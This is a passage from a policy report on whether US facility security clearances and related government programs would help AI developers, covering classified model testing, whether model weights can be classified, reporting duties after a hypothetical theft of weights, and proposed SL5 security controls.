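CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022) shows that the agency planned to use its existing nomination form for this program too. That suggests the program was active or about to start accepting people in late 2022. The document doesn't show how many companies participate now or whether any develop frontier AI models.

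If Cedar wanted ongoing discussions about attacks on its networks, this program would work better than a single briefing. Several cleared members of its security team could discuss the same threat with officials.

### Energy Department access permits

The Department of Energy lets a company apply on its own behalf for access to Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) covers information about civil uses of atomic energy that a company needs for its own business. If an employee needs the data for her job, her employer must apply.

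The permits don't cover nuclear weapons or anything classified Top Secret. For most Confidential data, the applicant only has to show a potential use in its business. For Secret data, it must explain which categories it needs and how it would use them in a specific project. These tests are much looser than the NISP's, which requires a connection to a government need.

If Cedar were developing a model to help engineers design nuclear reactors, it could plausibly apply for some of the data in the "nuclear technology" category, which includes reactor physics and fuel. The permit would be useless for checking whether Cedar's chatbot could help someone build a bomb, because the permit excludes weapons data. Uranium enrichment data would be difficult to get, because applicants generally have to be able to take part in enrichment, be able to use centrifuges in their business, or provide substantial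 professional services to a company that already has access.

The company has to disclose its directors, their citizenship and any foreign control. A company organized abroad can't apply, and most applicants for enrichment data are ineligible if they are under foreign ownership, control or influence. A permit doesn't clear any individual, so employees need separate approval from the department, and the company pays the established charges for that approval. *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees*, another regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers approval of the company's facility and protection of stored data.

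Permits normally last two years. Their commercial conditions could deter an AI developer. A company permitted to access enrichment data must license related inventions to the government at reasonable royalties, report quarterly on its technical work and let officials inspect its experimental equipment.

It isn't clear whether the Department of Energy still issues access permits, though officials revised its *Application for Access Permit* (2023) in December of that year. The form directs anyone who needs Restricted Data for government work to the relevant contracting office instead.

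The permit rules remained in force after an attempt to change them in 2026. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued in May, would have made them expire after five years unless officials extended them. The department withdrew that rule on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect, after receiving critical comments. An identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Neither the rules nor the revised form proves that anyone has recently received a permit, so a developer should ask the department before planning a project around one.

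### Testing AI models in classified settings

In 2024 the Department of Energy evaluated an Anthropic model in a Top Secret environment. A model can undergo a classified test without its developer's staff seeing anything classified. The date of Anthropic's facility clearance isn't public, so the company may not have held it during the evaluation.

Testing an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons may require a classified setting even if the developer trained the model entirely on public data. If a government scientist asks the model how to solve a weapons design problem and then marks the answer correct, the question could reveal what the government considers important, and the mark could confirm a secret. The answer might also contain Restricted Data.

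In the simplest arrangement, officials run the whole test on a copy of the model inside a classified system and send nothing classified back to the developer. This resembles the Army chatbot on the Secret network.

If the model stays on the developer's own commercial servers, officials can send it only unclassified questions, because the servers aren't approved for classified information and the developer's staff might be able to read the logs. Clearing one of the developer's employees wouldn't solve this.

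| Participant | Needs a personnel clearance? |
|---|---|
| Official or laboratory scientist who writes classified questions or reads the answers | Yes |
| Cloud provider's staff who can see data on the classified system | Yes, and the provider needs a facility clearance |
| Developer's engineer who delivers the model before the test | No, if she can't see or hear anything classified |
| Developer's engineer who fixes a fault during the test | Yes, if she could see the questions or answers |
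| Developer's manager who receives an unclassified score | No |
| Developer's researcher who studies the classified failures | Yes, and the developer may need a facility clearance |

The same reasoning applies to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under agreements with developers. Permission to test a model in a classified setting would let officials use classified questions. It wouldn't clear the developer's staff or, by itself, give the government grounds to sponsor the developer.

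Testing is easier to arrange without the developer's involvement, but the results are harder to act on. If officials report only that a model failed 12 of 100 questions, the developer's researchers won't know what to fix. Officials could write an unclassified description of the problem, such as a warning that the model gives too much help with a certain type of laboratory equipment. Under Homeland Security's directive for its own program, agencies should consider clearing people only when an unclassified version would be inadequate.

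An agency could also designate one of the developer's researchers to read the full results at a government site. She might learn enough to advise her uncleared managers to delay the model's release, if officials agreed on what she could tell them. Fixing the model would be harder, because she couldn't copy the classified questions into the company's training data or explain them to her team. If the fixes used those questions, the agency would need to sponsor the company for a facility clearance.

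## Would a facility clearance protect model weights?

A facility clearance would mostly not protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, but a clearance commits a company to protecting classified information, and the weights of a commercial AI model normally aren't classified. If a spy stole a cleared developer's commercial weights, the developer would have to tell the FBI, but the NISPOM would not have required it to secure them. A clearance may still help indirectly, because the government would vet some staff and give them access to classified warnings.

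### Why commercial weights normally aren't classified

The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified information as information that has been determined, under the executive order on classification or the Atomic Energy Act, to need protection for national security and has been designated as such. Obama's order allows information to be classified only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Commercial model weights normally meet none of these conditions.

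"Control" is the most debatable term, because the government regulates many things it doesn't own. An earlier White House classification order, from 1995, defined control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. No agency originates a commercial model's weights, so under that definition ordinary regulation of the developer wouldn't count as control. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* likewise describes the policy as protecting "government-held information".

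The government can restrict access to a private model without classifying it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

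Export law may therefore apply to commercial weights more easily than the NISPOM does. Companies commonly use a technology control plan to manage export-controlled technology, and the Commerce Department looks for physical security, information security and personnel screening in those plans. A developer could need all three for a controlled model even without a facility clearance.

Commercial weights normally aren't controlled unclassified information either. The definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems if it didn't come from an agency and nobody created or possessed it for one. Weights that a developer tuned for an agency under an unclassified contract might qualify if a law or government-wide policy calls for controls on that type of information. Even then, the rules for protecting them are outside the NISP. DCSA can check compliance during a security review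 only if a classified contract covers such information and DCSA has told the company how it will assess compliance.

### When weights could be classified

A model trained on classified data is the clearest exception. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a repost of a March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article, describes a plan to pair a copy of a commercial model with classified data in an accredited data center. A defense official told the magazine that the training should make models more accurate at certain tasks.

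No published government rule appears to settle whether weights trained on classified data take the data's classification. *Securing Sensitive AI*, an article from the government contractor Everforth ECS, asserts that such models "inherit the same classification" because attackers can recover training data from a model. By sending many queries, attackers may be able to infer whether a particular record was in the data, or reconstruct an approximate version of an image. If they have the weights, they can search them directly for traces of the data.

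A blog post from Canisius University uses a different test, based on what the model can produce. If a model on a Secret network can give a Top Secret answer, the post argues, the model itself is Top Secret and its operators must take it offline. Neither source has any official authority, and their tests can give different results:

- An agency tunes a model on 10,000 Secret maintenance reports, but the model learns only the Army's abbreviations. By its training data it is Secret. By its output it may be unclassified.
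- Another model combines several Secret facts and reaches a Top Secret conclusion. By its training data it is Secret. By its output it is Top Secret.

The NISPOM's definitions fit the output test slightly better. They define information as knowledge that someone can communicate, whatever its physical form, and derivative classification includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. A model that has memorized a Secret report fits that description, but one that has learned only abbreviations doesn't obviously fit. An agency would probably treat both as Secret, because nobody can test every possible prompt to prove that a model reveals nothing classified.

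Whichever test applies, the classification would cover the tuned copy and not the original. The developer would still have the original weights on its commercial servers, where a spy could get most of the model's general abilities. Likewise, a cleared cloud provider that runs an untuned copy for the Army must secure the Secret network and everything on it, but not the copy in the developer's own data center.

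Building a model under a classified contract doesn't automatically make its weights classified. A contract is classified if the work requires access to classified information, even if the product is unclassified. Suppose Birch, the hypothetical company with its own classified computers, trains an image-recognition model for the Army on unclassified photographs, and its engineers read a Secret briefing about where the Army will use the model. The weights meet the ownership condition because Birch produced them for the government. To classify them, an official would still have to decide that disclosing them could damage national security, perhaps because they reveal which vehicles the Army can recognize. If they reveal nothing of that kind, they may stay unclassified.

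Nuclear information is the hardest case because Restricted Data covers weapon design data regardless of who produced it. A model trained entirely on public material could in principle derive information that meets the definition. But the definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category, so a model that only repeats declassified physics wouldn't be producing Restricted Data. The NISPOM's general definition of classified information also requires a determination and a designation. Declaring a whole model classified would be a large step beyond finding that one answer contains Restricted Data, and there is no publicly known case of the government doing so with a commercial model.

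### What happens if a spy steals the weights?

Suppose Alder, which has six cleared engineers at an Army base, has just trained a commercial model that it hasn't released. The weights are on its unclassified network. A foreign intelligence service recruits one of Alder's uncleared researchers, who copies the weights over a weekend. Alder's security team notices the transfer on Monday.

| Duty under section 117.8 | Does it apply? |
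|---|---|
| Report espionage to the FBI in writing | Yes, because it covers actual, probable or possible espionage at any of the company's locations |
| Notify DCSA and send it a copy of that report | Yes |
| Report suspicious contacts | Only if the spy also approached a cleared employee or sought unauthorized access to a cleared facility |
| Report adverse information about the thief | No, because the researcher isn't cleared |
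| Report the loss of classified information | No |
| Report a cyber incident on a classified system | No |
| Report a cyber incident on an unclassified system | Only if a contract requires it |
| Give Defense Department investigators access to equipment | Only to determine whether the department's information was taken |

The duty to report to the FBI is the most useful of these duties for protecting weights, because a company might otherwise keep a theft quiet to protect its share price or reputation. Alder can first report by phone but must follow up in writing, whatever the FBI decides to do. However, the duty covers only what comes to Alder's attention, so an unnoticed transfer would have gone unreported.

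The rules for cyber incidents are narrower. If hackers had taken the weights remotely from an unclassified network, Alder's duty to report the incident would depend on its contracts. The regulation cites a standard Defense Department clause on such incidents, so Alder would have to check whether its contract included the clause and whether the clause covered that network.

Even after a reportable incident, a company has to give the department's investigators access only so they can determine whether information created by or for the department was taken and, if so, what. Alder's commercial weights don't fit that description. If the same server also held unclassified drawings made for an Army program, investigators could ask for its logs to see whether the drawings were taken. They might learn about the weights from those logs, but the paragraph wouldn't require Alder to give them access to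 other machines to trace the weights. Alder could offer that access voluntarily, and the FBI could investigate the theft as a crime whether or not Alder was cleared.

Alder's duties would be different if the thief were one of the six cleared engineers. Alder would have to report adverse information about her, and its insider threat program should have been looking for warning signs. The NISPOM defines an "insider" as a cleared worker with authorized access to any government or company resource, and commercial weights are a company resource. It defines an insider threat as harm to US national security, which could plausibly include giving an advanced AI model to a foreign government.

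The uncleared researcher isn't an insider under this definition, even if he has more access to the weights than all six engineers. The mandatory program could therefore leave out the employees who matter most. A sensible company would include them voluntarily.

DCSA might also question whether a company that lost its most valuable asset to theft can protect the Army's classified information. It can invalidate a clearance, which stops the company from bidding on or winning new classified contracts. Existing work can continue if the agency agrees. The risk of invalidation gives a cleared developer some reason to secure its whole network. But Alder keeps no classified material in its offices, so DCSA might struggle to connect the theft to any failure to protect classified information.

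### The case for indirect benefits

Supporters of clearances for AI companies point out that weights and military secrets need similar protection. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, argued in September 2025 that AI developers need the same safeguards as classified programs, including secure facilities and vetted people. The site has an interest in that conclusion, but security researchers also borrow heavily from classified practice.

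Government vetting is probably the most valuable benefit. A private employer has limited ways to discover whether a candidate has ties to a foreign intelligence service. In California, where most leading US developers have their headquarters, state law also requires an employer that commissions an investigative background report to disclose the scope of the inquiry, get the candidate's permission and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told senators that a counterintelligence assessment isn't something to share with a job candidate, according to Just Security. In a clearance investigation, the government can keep sensitive findings to itself and tell the employer only the result.

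In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of private vetting. They call this the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether that is good enough. If it isn't, they suggest that developers may need help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legislation.

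A facility clearance would provide vetting for the wrong group. If 40 of Alder's engineers manage its commercial weights, Alder can't request clearances for them unless they need classified information for a contract. Many of those engineers might also be ineligible because they aren't US citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are citizens, so the share who couldn't get a clearance is lower but probably still substantial.

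Just Security recommends matching the depth of vetting to a person's access to the model. Most employees would need only basic screening. Those who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would get a closer review, and the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would get the closest. Clearances depend instead on access to government secrets, so the cleared employees at Alder could be entirely different people from those with the most access to the model.

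Another possible benefit is access to classified briefings, which could help a cleared head of security improve the company's defenses. However, she could get some of them through Homeland Security's clearance program for individuals, even if her employer has no facility clearance.

The value of a briefing depends on how much the government knows. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. That could mean agencies have little to tell a developer, or that they share useful intelligence too slowly. A facility clearance would help with the second problem more than the first.

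Developers can also hire former intelligence officers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes this approach at OpenAI and Anthropic. A former officer can teach a company how spies recruit employees and what warning signs to look for, and the company doesn't need a facility clearance to employ her. However, her knowledge will gradually go out of date, and she can't pass on the secrets she learned in government.

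### Government help without a clearance

The federal government has offered AI companies many of these benefits without making a facility clearance a condition. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The help may include:

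- threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which experts attack a company's systems to find weaknesses
- assistance with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies can't undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support like that given to defense contractors

Some threat intelligence would be classified, so the people who received it would need individual access. Most of the other help wouldn't obviously require anyone at the company to see classified information. Government assistance with vetting could cover the engineers who manage commercial weights. A facility clearance can't cover them unless they also have classified work. Vetting assistance could also cover non-citizens, if agencies were willing to assess them.

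The memorandum gave officials 120 days, which ran out in early October 2026. It lists things the partnerships "may" include, so a company can't demand any of them. On November 30, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still argued that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, also calls for more government help. If the partnerships offer little, the indirect benefits of a clearance will look more attractive.

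### Could compliance get in the way?

NISPOM compliance could take time away from protecting weights. A security engineer who spends a month preparing for a DCSA review has less time to reduce the number of people who can copy a model. Most of the open weaknesses in DCSA's records concern people and paperwork, and fixing them may do little to secure a commercial network.

There seems to be no published measurement of this effect at AI companies. A large developer can hire separate compliance staff, as OpenAI's job postings suggest it is doing, so the cost may be small compared with its security budget. A start-up with three security engineers would face a harder choice. Some of the compliance work could also help protect weights. A company that has connected its personnel, IT and security teams to monitor six cleared engineers could extend that system to everyone with access to weights at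 fairly low extra cost, subject to privacy and employment law.

### What security experts recommend

RAND, a research organization, proposed five security levels for AI developers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarizes them by the attackers that each level can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
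| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organizations in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organizations in most of their top-priority operations |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled intelligence service would try to avoid detection and a victim might not announce the theft. The report also found that security varies between developers and may not stop sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

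Thiergart and colleagues set out what SL5 might require. Their nonprofit task force included security staff from AI developers, and they acknowledge contributions from senior security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI, though this doesn't mean either company endorses the draft. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

It recommends keeping the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights would sit in smaller "enclaves" that run only approved, digitally signed code. Researchers could run experiments elsewhere on the network but couldn't open interactive coding sessions inside the enclaves. The enclaves would also have a physical limit on how much data can leave, so a thief who defeated every other defense would still struggle to get the weights out.

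Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights, each stored in one byte, for a total of 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 billion bits per second, a thief could copy the model in about two hours and 13 minutes. If the enclave limited output to 100,000 bits per second, the same copy would take about two and a half years, even if the thief could use the whole connection. These speeds are illustrative, and a real limit would depend on how much output the model's legitimate users needed.

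The NISPOM has rough equivalents for several of the recommended controls, but they apply to different assets and people.

| Recommended for weights | Closest NISPOM requirement | What the NISPOM requirement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels of vetting, based on access to models and critical systems | Personnel clearances | People who need classified information for their work |
| Monitoring that increases with a person's access | Insider threat program | Cleared workers |
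| Two authorized people present in secure areas at all times | Two people to destroy Top Secret material | Top Secret material |
| Rooms built to standards for SCIFs | Approved storage, or a SCIF for SCI | Classified material |
| Isolated network and weight enclaves | DCSA authorization of computer systems | Systems that process classified information |
| AI chips that keep weights encrypted outside the chip | None specific to AI chips | Not applicable |

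The draft makes the difference in coverage explicit by replacing "classified information" in the standards for intelligence facilities with "SL5-protected information", which includes the designated models. The company's chief security officer approves the rooms, and the highest level of private vetting replaces a government clearance. A developer could therefore adopt much of the physical protection used for classified intelligence without finding a sponsor.

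A company couldn't simply move its commercial weights into a room that DCSA had approved for classified work. Birch, for example, has approval to store classified material for a government requirement, and its commercial product has no such requirement. Its uncleared researchers would also lose unrestricted access to the model. Birch could build a second room to a similar design, though, and the experience of building the first would probably help.

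Even a system authorized for Secret data wouldn't meet the proposed standard. Thiergart and colleagues plan to add controls to the Defense Department's impact level 6, and some of those controls need hardware that isn't yet good enough. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely partly on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and the security claims for commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

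*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for hardware that protects weights directly. It calls securing weights against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. A facility clearance would help with parts of personnel and facility security, mainly for classified work, but it wouldn't give a developer more secure chips.

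The proposed standard also has serious drawbacks. Its isolated network suits a model that a developer uses internally, such as one that automates AI research, much better than a chatbot with millions of customers. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media, which could make training one model across several sites impractical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. A developer that wants this level of protection would have to start long before it knew whether any agency would sponsor it.
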